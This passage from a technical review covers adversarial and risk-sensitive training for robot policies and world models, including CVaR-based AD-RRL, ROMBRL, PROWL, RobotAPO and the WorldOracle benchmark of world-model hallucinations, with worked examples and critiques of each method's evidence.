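StressDream's attacker influenced the policy only through the weights of recorded demonstrations. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) introduces AD-RRL, which trains the policy directly on generated bad outcomes. A diffusion model generates short trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) that go badly for the current policy. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on these trajectories, the improved policy collects new data, and the cycle repeats. The attack therefore always targets the latest policy, which most of the experiments described so far did not attempt.

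### The average over the worst cases

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward. AD-RRL instead maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average total reward in the worst fraction α of cases. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero.

Take the three scenes from the sorting arm's camera again. Normal light has probability 0.90 and loss 0.1, dim light 0.099 and 0.7, and a garbled frame 0.001 and 1.0, so the mean loss is about 0.16. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of the garbled frame and dim light, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.1:

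CVaR = (0.001 · 1.0 + 0.099 · 0.7) / 0.1 ≈ 0.70

The garbled frame makes up only 1 per cent of this tenth.

An attacker who may multiply the probability of any scene by at most 1/α causes exactly the same average loss:

maximise over q: Σ q(o) · L(o), subject to q(o) ≤ p(o)/α and Σ q(o) = 1

The attacker raises the average loss by moving probability from scenes with a lower loss to scenes with a higher one. The best attack therefore raises the probability of the worst scene to its limit, then that of the next worst, until the probabilities add up to one. Each of these scenes is now 1/α times as likely, so their original probabilities add up to α. They are the worst fraction α, and the average loss under this attack is the CVaR. In the example, the attacker can raise the garbled frame from 0.1 to 1 per cent and dim light from 9.9 to 99 per cent, which reduces the probability of normal light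 to zero.

Unlike the KL penalty, this cap makes the attacker's choice depend only on the order of the losses, not on their size. If the garbled frame's loss were 1,000, it would still make up 1 per cent of the examples, although it would dominate the average. A smaller α gives less protection. The garbled frame's share is 10 per cent at α = 0.01 and 100 per cent at α = 0.001. The cap limits each scene separately, so if 5 per cent of a generator's outputs were garbled in different ways and had the highest losses, they would fill half of the worst tenth.

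The reference probabilities may also be wrong. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) shows that if the true probabilities may be up to K times the assumed ones, an engineer can allow for this by replacing α with α/K. For example, if some scenes may be twice as common as the recordings suggest, an engineer who wants to protect the arm in the worst tenth of cases would use the worst twentieth.

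### One budget for the whole run

AD-RRL applies the cap to whole trajectories. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved that optimising the CVaR of a run's total cost also protects against an attacker who changes the environment's probabilities at every step, provided a single budget limits all the changes together.

Suppose the sorting arm's gripper has a one in ten chance of slipping at each of ten moments. Normally, it slips all ten times in one run in ten billion. An attacker who could raise the probability of each slip tenfold would make this happen in every run. If the tenfold cap applies to the probability of the whole run instead, the attacker can raise the frequency of that sequence only to one in a billion. StressDream lacks this protection against long chains of coincidences. Limits on single steps are also hard to set, as *ACReL*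 (2021), a paper on an earlier adversarial method for CVaR, points out.

### Steering a trajectory towards low reward

Each round of AD-RRL has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The program trains a diffusion model to remove noise from stored trajectories, and a second network, Z, to predict a trajectory's total reward.
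3. It generates new trajectories of ten time steps, each beginning from a stored real state, and steers them towards a low predicted reward.
4. It updates the policy on the generated trajectories with advantage actor-critic, a standard method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

The diffusion model learns only to imitate the stored data. Its weights receive no training as an attacker, and the attack comes entirely from a push that the program adds at each denoising step:

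xᵢ₋₁ = m(xᵢ) − cᵢ · vᵢ · gᵢ + √vᵢ · n

cᵢ = √( 2 · log(1/α) / (N · vᵢ · ‖gᵢ‖²) )

m(xᵢ) is the model's usual estimate of the slightly cleaner trajectory, n is fresh noise, vᵢ is the variance of that noise, and N is the number of denoising steps. The gradient gᵢ measures how the predicted reward changes with the states, so subtracting it makes the trajectory worse for the robot. Because cᵢ divides by the length of the gradient, the size of the push doesn't depend on how sharply the predicted reward changes. With α = 0.1 and 50 denoising steps, each push is about 0.3 times the standard deviation of the noise.

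The program pushes only the states. If it pushed the actions too, the easiest route to a low reward would be to make the robot act badly, and the trajectory would no longer show what the current policy does. The actions instead come from the method on which AD-RRL builds, PolyGRAD, which Rigter, Yamada and Posner (2023), in *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion*, introduced. It starts with random states and random actions and refines both together. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished states and moves each action towards those the policy would probably choose there:

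a ← a + δ · ∇ₐ log π(a | s) + noise

For a Gaussian policy, this pulls the action towards the mean. PolyGRAD adjusts δ automatically until the generated actions vary about as much as the policy's own.

Foffano and colleagues claim that their choice of cᵢ keeps every trajectory within the 1/α cap, but their proof has a gap. They check the ratio of the new density to the old one only at the centre of the shifted bell curve. The ratio keeps growing in the direction of the shift, so it is higher for the half of random draws that land further out. The formula does limit the average logarithm of the ratio, the KL divergence, to at most log(1/α), or 2.3 at α = 0.1. In the three-scene example, the worst attacker within that KL limit would give the garbled frame about 13 per cent of the probability, compared with 1 per cent under the cap. AD-RRL may therefore produce more degenerate trajectories than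 its theory implies.

### Generating the run all at once

Most world models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. If each prediction adds an error of 1 mm and existing errors grow by 20 per cent per step, the predicted position is off by 26 mm after ten steps, and the policy has been responding to increasingly wrong states. A model that generates the whole trajectory processes all the steps together in every denoising round, so it can still correct an early state that does not fit the later ones.

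Rigter and colleagues tested whether this helps. They trained several world models on the same million recorded steps from each of three simulated robots, then replayed the actions from the generated runs in the simulator. For runs of ten steps, PolyGRAD was the most accurate on one robot and second on the other two, behind a diffusion model that predicted one step at a time. It also did better than a step-by-step transformer with the same network architecture, but its errors were larger when it generated 50 or 200 steps at once. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from diffusion itself. Generating the whole run has a clearer advantage in speed, because the step-by-step diffusion model has to repeat the entire denoising process for every time step.

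AD-RRL generates trajectories of only ten steps, while a full run in some of its test tasks can last 1,000. This keeps prediction errors small but also limits the attack, because a trajectory counts as bad only if it brings little reward within those ten steps. If a robot leans too far forward while still moving fast and falls 30 steps later, the steering does little to make that movement more likely to be generated.

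### Results on five simulated robots

Foffano and colleagues used five tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Reacher is an arm that has to touch a target, and InvertedPendulum is a cart that balances a pole. AD-RRL trained for 1.5 million steps with fixed physics. The tests then changed one or more of the following:

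- body mass, ground friction and gravity for Hopper and HalfCheetah
- body mass and friction for Walker
- the torque that the motors produce for Reacher
- cart mass, pole mass and gravity for InvertedPendulum

The comparison included PolyGRAD and two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and TRPO, none of which has a special defence. DR-PPO adds domain randomisation to PPO by varying the physics during training, M2TD3 trains against the worst physics within a given range, and CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO. The table gives the average total reward under the original physics, with its standard error. Higher is better, including for Reacher, where all scores are negative.

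| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −3.97 ± 0.13 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| TRPO | 3,270 ± 273 | 2,015 ± 540 | 3,091 ± 268 | −6.22 ± 0.85 | 961 ± 39 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.17 ± 0.57 | 1,000 ± 0 |
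| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.80 ± 1.44 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| CPPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.06 ± 0.32 | 980 ± 20 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.28 ± 5.75 | 635 ± 192 |

The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative because AD-RRL uses the same underlying method and adds adversarial steering. With only five runs per method, AD-RRL's advantage is clear on Reacher but not on HalfCheetah. The gap on Walker is large but still less than twice its standard error.

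The paper's graphs of performance under changed physics show AD-RRL matching or exceeding the other methods across most of the tested range. On Hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher with the original physics but lost more reward when the physics changed. On Reacher, the methods' scores were closer together. AD-RRL's performance fell under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in InvertedPendulum. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model rarely generates trajectories with such conditions because it has to stay close to the physics in its data.

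The paper's explanation raises a question about why the method works. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the same starting state and actions always lead to the same result. A heavier body would produce movements that have zero probability in the training environment, and an attacker limited by a cap on probability ratios cannot add them, however high the cap. The steering can therefore select only unlucky starting states and actions, or outcomes that the simulator would never produce but the imperfect diffusion model might. Those outcomes may resemble the effects of a heavier body or a slippery floor, but nothing ensures that they do.

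A comparison with random pushes of the same strength would show whether steering towards low reward matters, or whether any disturbance of the generated states makes the policy more robust. Some of the other baselines are also weak. DR-PPO did much worse than PPO on Reacher, and M2TD3 apparently never learned to control Hopper, so beating them on those tasks is weak evidence for AD-RRL. The experiments leave out Dreamer-v3, a world-model method that outperformed PolyGRAD in Rigter and colleagues' tests.

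Computing time further complicates the comparison. AD-RRL took 3 days and 20 hours per task on a data-centre graphics card, and PolyGRAD took 2 days and 14 hours. PPO and DR-PPO took about half an hour on a laptop, and M2TD3 took two to three and a half hours. The researchers therefore also tested the methods without a world model with twice as many training steps. AD-RRL still did as well or better on average, but M2TD3 beat it on Walker when the physics changed. Doubling the steps makes up little of the difference in time, since AD-RRL trained for more than 180 times as long as DR-PPO. AD-RRL's data efficiency matters most when each step must be run on a real robot, but all these experiments were in simulation.

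### States instead of camera images

The policies in these tests observe short lists of joint angles, positions and speeds, with 11 numbers for Hopper. A ten-step Hopper trajectory, including actions and rewards, has about 150 numbers, while the initial noise for one second of StressDream's robot-arm video has 57,600. Because the policies receive no camera images, the results provide no evidence about robustness to lighting, backgrounds or camera position. They concern changes in how the robot's body moves, which an edited photograph cannot show.

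To use the method on the sorting arm, engineers would need a video world model in place of the small diffusion model, and a network that predicts reward from unfinished video. They would also have to run the policy on an estimate of the finished images at every denoising step to keep the actions consistent. With a large VLA, this would take a lot of compute, although working with compressed images could reduce it.

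PolyGRAD could be difficult to use with some policies because it needs the gradient of an action's probability. This is easy to compute for a Gaussian policy, but not for a VLA that chooses discrete action tokens. Rigter and colleagues also found that the generated actions stopped matching the policy's distribution when the policy became nearly deterministic. Handling objects is another problem, because AD-RRL's derivation assumes that rewards and movements change smoothly. When a tin is at the edge of the gripper, a millimetre's difference in position can determine whether it falls, and the gradient may not reflect this.

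### Could the policy become too cautious?

A policy trained for the worst cases may give up reward in ordinary ones. Suppose the sorting arm, when it works quickly, sorts ten objects in 95 per cent of minutes and none in the other 5 per cent, because it drops something and has to stop. When it works slowly, it always sorts eight. The quick method averages 9.5 objects a minute, but only five in its worst tenth of minutes, half of which are zeros. Training at α = 0.1 therefore favours the slow method, which sorts 1.5 fewer objects a minute on average. Training at α = 0.5 favours the quick method, because its worst half of minutes averages nine. The two methods are equal at α = 0.25.

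The slow method is too cautious if the reward already reflects all the harm done by a dropped object. Maximising the average reward is then enough, and a low α makes the arm slower than it should be. Some extra caution is justified if drops will be more common in the workshop than in training.

Foffano and colleagues' results with the original physics show no such loss. Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah earn most of their reward by moving forward, so an overly cautious policy would score badly, yet AD-RRL stayed within about 2 per cent of PolyGRAD on Hopper and had a higher average on the other two. One possible reason is that a policy trained in an imperfect world model learns to exploit places where the model predicts too much reward. Steering the generated trajectories towards low reward would counteract these overestimates and could also improve ordinary performance.

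However, good average performance and safety conflict little in these tasks, because a stable gait helps with both. The sorting arm would be a harder test, because it has to trade speed against reliability. AD-RRL also trains its policy only on steered trajectories, so in a task with such a conflict, good outcomes would be rarer in the training data than in normal operation.

A policy can also receive low reward without making a mistake, because a generated trajectory may have the robot already toppling beyond recovery. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* describes a method that uses the agent's regret, instead of low reward, to guide a diffusion-based generator of training environments. Dennis and colleagues used the same measure to avoid rewarding their attacker for unsolvable mazes.

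## Systems in which the attacker and its opponent both learn

AD-RRL's diffusion model learned only to imitate recorded trajectories, and a fixed formula turned its outputs into attacks. An attacker can also learn from its opponent's mistakes, so training changes both. The opponent is sometimes a policy and sometimes a video model that researchers want to make more accurate.

### A world model that works against the policy

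A policy trained inside a world model often learns to exploit the model's errors. The sorting arm might learn to release tins in mid-air because the model wrongly predicts that they hover. In *Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* (2024), Berdica, Li and colleagues made the world model the attacker in order to train the policy in worlds that are difficult but solvable, as Dennis and colleagues did with mazes. The maze method needs an environment with adjustable settings, such as the positions of walls, whereas a world model needs only recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also builds a curriculum from worlds that a learned model generates.

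Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give exact objectives for a game of this kind:

policy: maximise over θ J(θ, φ*)

world model: φ* = the φ in Φ that minimises J(θ, φ)

Φ = all φ for which the average of KL( P̄(· | s, a) ‖ P_φ(· | s, a) ) is at most ε

J is the total reward that a policy with parameters θ collects in a world model with parameters φ. P̄ is an ordinary world model fitted to the recordings, and P_φ is the attacker's version. The average is over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. The KL divergence has the same direction as in Wen and Yang's method, so the attacker must keep every outcome that P̄ predicts but may add new ones.

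The limit does not apply directly to situations outside the recordings. If people always moved the tins slowly, the attacker incurs little penalty for predicting that a fast-moving tin always slips, and the policy will learn to move slowly too. Some of this caution is deliberate, because nobody can check what would happen at higher speeds. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in performance between the learned policy and the best possible one grows at most with the square root of ε plus a term that shrinks as recordings accumulate. The proof assumes that the true environment lies inside Φ, so ε must not be too small either.

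The ROMBRL method was tested on twelve simulated locomotion tasks with added noise and three simulated tasks in controlling a fusion reactor. It achieved the best overall results under noise and roughly matched the best existing methods without noise. None of the tests used camera images or a physical robot.

### Enemy units designed by a learning attacker

In *Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker to create hostile situations for a team of four simulated defenders. The attacker chooses enemy units, and an ordinary game engine calculates what they do. Hill calls the attacker an implicit world model, although it doesn't predict anything.

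The game is played on a grid of 10 lanes and 30 rows. The attacker places units at the top, choosing 13 properties for each, including its lane, health, speed and range. The units move down the grid and shoot at any defender in their lane. The defenders share one policy and can move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability. They lose if one of them dies or a unit gets past them.

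Energy limits the attacker. It accumulates over time, and the price of a unit rises faster than its strength, so the attacker must choose between many weak units and a few strong ones. Every training game continues until the defenders lose, so the total rewards for a game of T steps are

attacker: 1 − 0.001 · T − 0.03 · (attempts to buy a unit it cannot afford)

defenders: −1 + 0.001 · T + 0.05 · (units destroyed)

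The difficulty adjusts without a preset schedule, because when the defenders learn to survive longer, the attacker's reward falls and training favours units that beat the new defence. Without discounting, winning in 19 steps instead of 83 adds only 0.064 to the attacker's total reward, about as much as avoiding two failed purchases. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which makes an early win more valuable.

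Both sides updated their policies at the same time with PPO, in a single run of 500 games on a laptop. The attacker learned to send a tough unit down a lane with a heavily armed one behind it ("tandem") and to attack both edges of the grid at once ("flanking"). The defenders learned to spread out across lanes or gather in one to concentrate their fire. The table gives the share of games in which each tactic appeared.

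| Who learned | Steps survived | Tandem | Flanking | Spreading | Gathering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 83 | 98.2% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 81.4% |
| Neither (random actions) | 19 | 6.7% | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Defenders only | 216 | – | – | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Attacker only | 14 | 21.2% | 13.7% | – | – |

Longer games offer more chances to use a tactic, which exaggerates the contrast between the first two rows. Per step, the trained attacker still used tandem about 20 times as often as the random one, and flanking about nine times as often. The last two rows support Hill's claim that these tactics develop mainly against an opponent that also learns.

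These results don't show that the defenders became more robust. The defenders that trained alone survived for 216 steps, but against a much easier opponent. Hill did not swap the opponents, which would have shown whether defenders from the two-sided training also do better against an attacker they did not train against. Hill also never removed or changed the energy limit, so its effect is unknown.

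### A policy that looks for a video model's mistakes

Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, reverse the usual roles. A policy plays Minecraft and receives a reward when a video world model predicts the consequences of its actions badly. The program then trains the world model on those runs. The objectives are

world model: minimise ½ · (average loss on human recordings) + ½ · (average loss on stored failures)

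policy: maximise average score(τ) − c · average KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here τ is one run of the game and π_ref is a frozen copy of the network from which the policy started, VPT, which had already learned to play Minecraft. The penalty keeps the policy's choice of actions close to ordinary play, for the reasons set out earlier for KL penalties in general, and c plays the part of β. The score is

score(τ) = z(e) + λ · z(m) + Δe

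The error e is the distance between the predicted and real frames in a compressed code. The motion error m compares how each pixel moves in the two videos, because a model can generate a convincing scene that doesn't follow a command to turn. The function z puts both errors on a common scale, and Δe is the change in e since the program last checked the run. A run therefore loses priority once the model has learned to predict it.

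Training repeats this cycle:

1. The policy plays one episode in the real game.
2. The world model receives the opening frames and all the actions, and predicts what follows.
3. The program scores the prediction and stores the run in a buffer of 256, discarding the run with the lowest priority when the buffer is full.
4. After every 16 episodes, PPO updates the policy.
5. After every 24 episodes, the program trains the world model for 500 to 1,024 steps, half on stored failures and half on human recordings, and then scores the whole buffer again.

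Training updates only about 280 million of the world model's 1.3 billion parameters, mainly those that connect actions to images, to preserve what the model has learned about appearance. The game can produce the true frames for any sequence of actions, so the correct output is available for every attack.

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to resolve two inconsistencies between the paper's equations and its algorithm. The policy's reward is the whole score in the equations but only e in the algorithm. The algorithm also reverses the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π), the direction used in ROMBRL. This direction would permit actions that ordinary players never take.

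The most useful comparison is with a world model that received the same extra training on runs from the frozen VPT policy. In the table, lower numbers are better. The first four rows use three building tasks that none of the models had trained on, with c = 1.0 and λ = 0.10. The last two rows use c = 1.5 and λ = 0.25.

| Test | Original model | Extra training on ordinary play | PROWL |
|---|---|---|---|
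| New tasks, prediction error | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| New tasks, motion error | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Hardest tenth, prediction error | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Hardest tenth, motion error | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Failures found by other attackers, prediction error | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 |
| Visual difference after 10 seconds | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.695 |

PROWL did better in every row, but extra training on ordinary play produced most of the improvement in motion error on new tasks. The paper says that PROWL's advantage widens on harder clips. Its advantage over the model with equal extra training does grow in motion error, from 4 to 7 per cent, but shrinks in prediction error, from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent.

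Güzel and colleagues trained only once with each setting and report different settings for different tests, so chance and the choice of setting may account for part of these small gains. They also did not train a new policy inside the improved world model, so they did not test whether better predictions lead to better actions.

The experiments weakened the penalty that restrains the attacker but did not remove it. With c = 0.5, the policy learned to swing the camera back and forth about twice as fast as policies under stronger penalties. This changes almost every pixel and guarantees a large error, but the model learns little about the game from it, and the error on the stored runs stayed high. This attacker also found none of the 27 new combinations of actions that the others did, such as turning while sprinting and moving sideways. The attacker with an intermediate penalty found the most,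 since c = 1.5 kept the policy closer to its starting behaviour. On the 27 combinations, PROWL's motion error was 9.1 per cent lower than after equal training on ordinary play.

### Near misses for a robot video generator

*RobotAPO* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to turn an instruction and a first image into a video of a robot doing the task. Another network can extract the robot's movements from the video for a real robot to carry out. This process fails if an object in the video moves before the gripper touches it, even when every frame looks good.

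The researchers first collected such mistakes from the generator. Two people independently checked each of 12,935 generated videos, and the researchers kept 10,000 with a visible physical error, such as a gripper passing through an object. They paired each failed video y⁻ with a real recording y⁺ that had the same instruction and first image.

The generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. For a noisy video (1 − σ) · x + σ · n, it predicts the difference u = n − x between the noise n and the clean video x. Let E(y) be its squared error on a video y, and R(y) the amount by which this error has fallen since the start of the adversarial training. For each failed video, the generator minimises

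−log sigmoid( γ · [ R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) ] )

where γ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the generator becomes better at predicting the real video than the failed one. Its gradient is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(γ · [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)]), which is 0.5 when the generator treats both videos alike but only 0.007 when the quantity inside the sigmoid reaches 5. A fixed set of failures therefore provides less and less to learn from.

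An adversarial module supplies new ones. It starts from a noisy version of the real video and mixes its own prediction u_a with the generator's prediction u_g:

u_h = u_g + λ · (u_a − u_g)

With a small λ, the result h is a near miss, a slight departure from what the generator would have produced. The generator has to rank the real video above both the collected failure and the near miss. Two more terms in its loss, called the anchor and the regulariser, keep its error on real videos low and limit how far its weights change. The adversary minimises

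−log sigmoid( γ · [ R_a(y⁻) − R_a(y⁺) ] ) − λ_adv · (the generator's loss on the near miss)

R_a is the same measure as R, calculated for the adversary. The first term trains the adversary to predict failed videos better than real ones. The effect of the second becomes clearer if we insert the formula for u_h into the generator's error:

E(h) = ‖u_g − u_h‖² = λ² · ‖u_a − u_g‖²

The adversary has to reduce this error to raise the generator's loss, so its prediction moves towards the generator's. Together, the terms favour mistakes that the generator is already close to making. The generator first trains alone, and then the two train in turns, each while the other stays fixed. The adversary is not used after training.

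To test whether the adversary had learned anything specific, the team replaced its learned direction with a random one of the same length. In 64 pairs of videos, the learned direction produced a local physical error in 37.5 per cent and the random one in 20.3 per cent.

Each version of the generator produced 51 videos, and a real robot replayed the movements extracted from them without correction. An automatic judge separately rated the physics of 1,000 videos from each version on a scale from 1 to 5.

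| Version | Physics rating | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 3.04 | 33.3% |
| Without the adversary | 3.13 | 49.0% |
| Without the anchor and regulariser | 3.08 | 35.3% |
| Complete system | 3.49 | 64.7% |

Removing the anchor and regulariser reduced performance most, but both restrain the generator, not its attacker. The closest test of the attacker's own settings varied the coupling strength, λ_adv. The physics rating rose from 3.27 at zero to 3.49 at 0.05, then fell to 3.42 at 0.10. At zero, the adversary still created near misses, but the generator learned only from the collected failures. This gave more than a third of the improvement over having no adversary, and the rest came from the adversary responding to the generator's current weaknesses.

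On the robot, RobotAPO's advantage over the starting generator is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that the adversary itself contributed is weaker. RobotAPO's leads of 17.6 and 19.6 points over two other training methods have confidence intervals that include zero, and removing the adversary reduced performance by only 15.7 points in the same number of trials. The ratings of 1,000 videos are more precise, but an automatic judge produced them.

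### Going round in circles

An attacker and a policy that learn against each other can both keep changing without getting better. Suppose a sorting arm's attacker places a lamp on the left. The policy adapts, the attacker moves the lamp to the right, and the policy adapts again but forgets how to work with the lamp on the left. The attacker can then return to its first move, so the policy can keep beating each new attack without ever learning to handle both lamp positions.

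A very small game shows how gradient steps cause this. The policy chooses a number x to make x · y small, the attacker chooses y to make it large, and the balance point is x = y = 0. If both take a step of size η at once,

x ← x − η · y

y ← y + η · x

then x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² every time. With η = 0.1, the players are 64 per cent further from the balance point after 100 steps. If they take turns instead, they circle it without approaching.

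Penalizing the attacker by (c/2) · y² changes its step to y ← y + η · (x − c · y), and with small steps x and y now spiral inwards. Limiting the attacker can therefore stabilize the game as well as keep the attacker's inputs realistic.

ROMBRL goes further by letting the policy anticipate the attacker's reply. In the small game with the penalty, the attacker's best reply to x is y = x/c. The policy takes this into account by using the step

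x ← x − η · (y + x/c)

The added term moves x towards zero even before the attacker has reacted. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. RAMBO, an earlier method, updates the policy and the world model in turn and ignores the follower's dependence on the leader, which Chen and colleagues say causes instability. Their own method is guaranteed to converge only near a solution and for smooth functions. Its update step also requires second derivatives, which would take a lot of computation for a large video model.

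PROWL and RobotAPO instead store past failures. PROWL's buffer raises a failure's priority if the world model starts to forget it, but can drop a solved failure once 256 others rank higher. RobotAPO uses its collected failures throughout training. *Adversarial Curriculum Generation for World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Leonetti, 2026) replays old environments and also penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for them.

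Hill's system has no such memory. The defenders' survival time rose overall but dropped repeatedly. Hill interprets this pattern as a productive arms race, but part of it could equally be cycling. Testing the final defenders against saved copies of earlier attackers would distinguish the two explanations.

### When the attacker wins too easily

A policy that fails every time learns little from a pass-or-fail reward, because all its attempts earn the same reward. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of this reward is p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time but about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

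In RAMBO, the world model can predict such poor outcomes that the policy's training breaks down. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that RAMBO severely underestimated the expected reward and that its gradients could explode. ROMBRL adjusts the strength of its KL penalty during training to keep the attacker near a chosen limit, whereas RAMBO uses a fixed strength.

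Hill's energy budget slows the attacker down but doesn't guarantee that the defenders can survive what it sends. The defenders still receive small rewards for each step and each destroyed unit, so they can learn something from a game they lose. Li and Leonetti's attacker edits small grid worlds to find ones that a world model predicts badly. The attacker may change only a fixed share of the cells, and a search program checks that the goal is reachable.

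A world model can learn from the true next frame however wrong its prediction was, so it doesn't need to beat the attacker. For PROWL, an attacker is therefore too strong when it finds large errors that aren't worth correcting, as with the whipping camera. The term Δe should lower the priority of runs on which the model improves, but it doesn't show whether an unsolved run is useful.

### The same attack every time

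An attacker that finds one effective trick gains little by looking for another while the first still works. Zhao and colleagues had this problem when they searched for failures alone, and it can also occur in the games described here. Hill's attacker used its tandem tactic in nearly every game, about eight times per game on average. Its reward does not favour variety, apart from a small bonus in PPO for less predictable actions.

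Li and Leonetti deal with the problem directly. Their attacker's reward is

λ₁ · (prediction error) + λ₂ · (validity) + λ₃ · (novelty of the layout)

so repeating a layout earns less. They report that the world model did better in unfamiliar grid worlds, and needed less data, than one trained on random layouts.

PROWL does not reward novelty. It has a PPO bonus for unpredictable actions and occasionally replays runs it has not used for a while, but camera whipping still dominated when the KL penalty was weak. RobotAPO balances its collected failures across five types of physical error, but not the adversary's near misses, and the tests did not count how many types the near misses covered. The real robot's success rate could still have improved if the adversary had produced only premature movements.

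### Video, a learning policy and a physical robot

None of these systems trains a video generator's weights against a robot policy and then tests that policy on hardware. RobotAPO comes closest on hardware, but its opponent is the video generator. The network that extracts the movements stays frozen, and no robot policy learns from the attacks. ROMBRL trains a world model against a policy, but only in simulations without video. PROWL has both a video model and a learning policy, but the policy is the attacker and controls a Minecraft character instead of a robot.

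In *Introducing PROWL*, Hawke (2026) suggests that physics simulators and real robots could in future supply the correct answers for such training. PROWL's schedule would require 24 real runs on the sorting arm before each update of the world model. Engineers would also have to limit the arm's speed and force, since shaking the arm violently would be the equivalent of whipping the camera.

For both sides to learn, the next step would be to train the video model against the arm's policy. A frozen copy of the original video model could serve as the standard of realism, as P̄ does in ROMBRL. The final test would compare the arm's policy, in unfamiliar real scenes, with a policy trained on the same number of videos from the frozen copy.

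## When the generator gets the physics wrong

A video model can be used to judge realism only if its videos match what real robots and objects do. Most of the attackers described so far depend on that match. The noise penalties in *StressDream*, for example, cannot correct a world model that is wrong about how tins fall. Researchers call a convincing but false prediction a hallucination.

### Replaying real actions in a world model

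*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026), a benchmark published in October, tests how well world models reproduce real events. The researchers recorded robots and people handling objects, then gave each world model the first camera image and the full list of recorded movements. Each model generated a video of what should follow, which the researchers compared with the recording. In one example, the generated video shows the gripper picking up a piece of fruit that it missed in the recording.

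The 335 test recordings cover two robots and human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers. Most recordings show two minutes of repeated attempts under human control, and about 40 per cent of those attempts fail. Another 60 recordings, averaging 23 seconds, show π0.5 controlling the two-armed AgiBot G2 robot. Before testing five of the seven models on this robot, the researchers fine-tuned them on 30 hours of other recordings, in which about a fifth of the attempts failed or went poorly.

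To score outcomes, a vision-language model looks at the real image at the end of each attempt and writes J short statements about it, such as "the red apple is on the table". It then checks which statements are also true of the generated image:

outcome score = (100 / J) · Σ yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if statement j is true and 0 if it is not. An alignment score measures whether the arm and the objects are in the right place throughout the video. It is highest when they are within 30 pixels of their real positions and falls to zero at 150 pixels.

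| Model, on the AgiBot G2 | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Outcome, π0.5 in control | Alignment, first 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 57 | 81 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 62 | 54 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 44 | 54 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 34 | 67 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 27 | 57 |

GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage here because its developers had pretrained it on a similar robot, the AgiBot G1. On the other robot, Cosmos 3 reproduced outcomes better over whole recordings, scoring 63 compared with 49.

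These scores probably overstate how often the models get the decisive event right. Suppose there are three fruits on the table and the gripper misses the apple. A video that shows the apple in the gripper and the other two fruits untouched still scores 67, because two of the three statements are true.

All seven models reproduced the movements of the arm or hand better than those of the objects. Cosmos 3 had an alignment score of 89 for the arm and 45 for the objects, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. An engineer who checks only whether the arm follows its commands could therefore trust a video that shows the wrong result.

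For *StressDream*'s robot-arm experiments, Seo and colleagues fine-tuned *Ctrl-World* on their own tasks and a different robot, so its low scores do not directly apply there. The scores are still a reason to check the model's predictions before relying on the failures that a search with it finds.

### Why the errors tend towards success

The outcome score does not distinguish false successes from false failures, and Duan and colleagues show examples of both. In one of their videos, a drawer stays open although the real robot closed it.

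Other experiments suggest that false successes are more common. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes "hallucinated success" as the most common error of world models trained on human-collected data. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that Cosmos-Predict 2 often showed a successful grasp when the commanded movement narrowly missed the object. The unsteered videos in *StressDream* showed the same bias, even though the world model's training data included failures.

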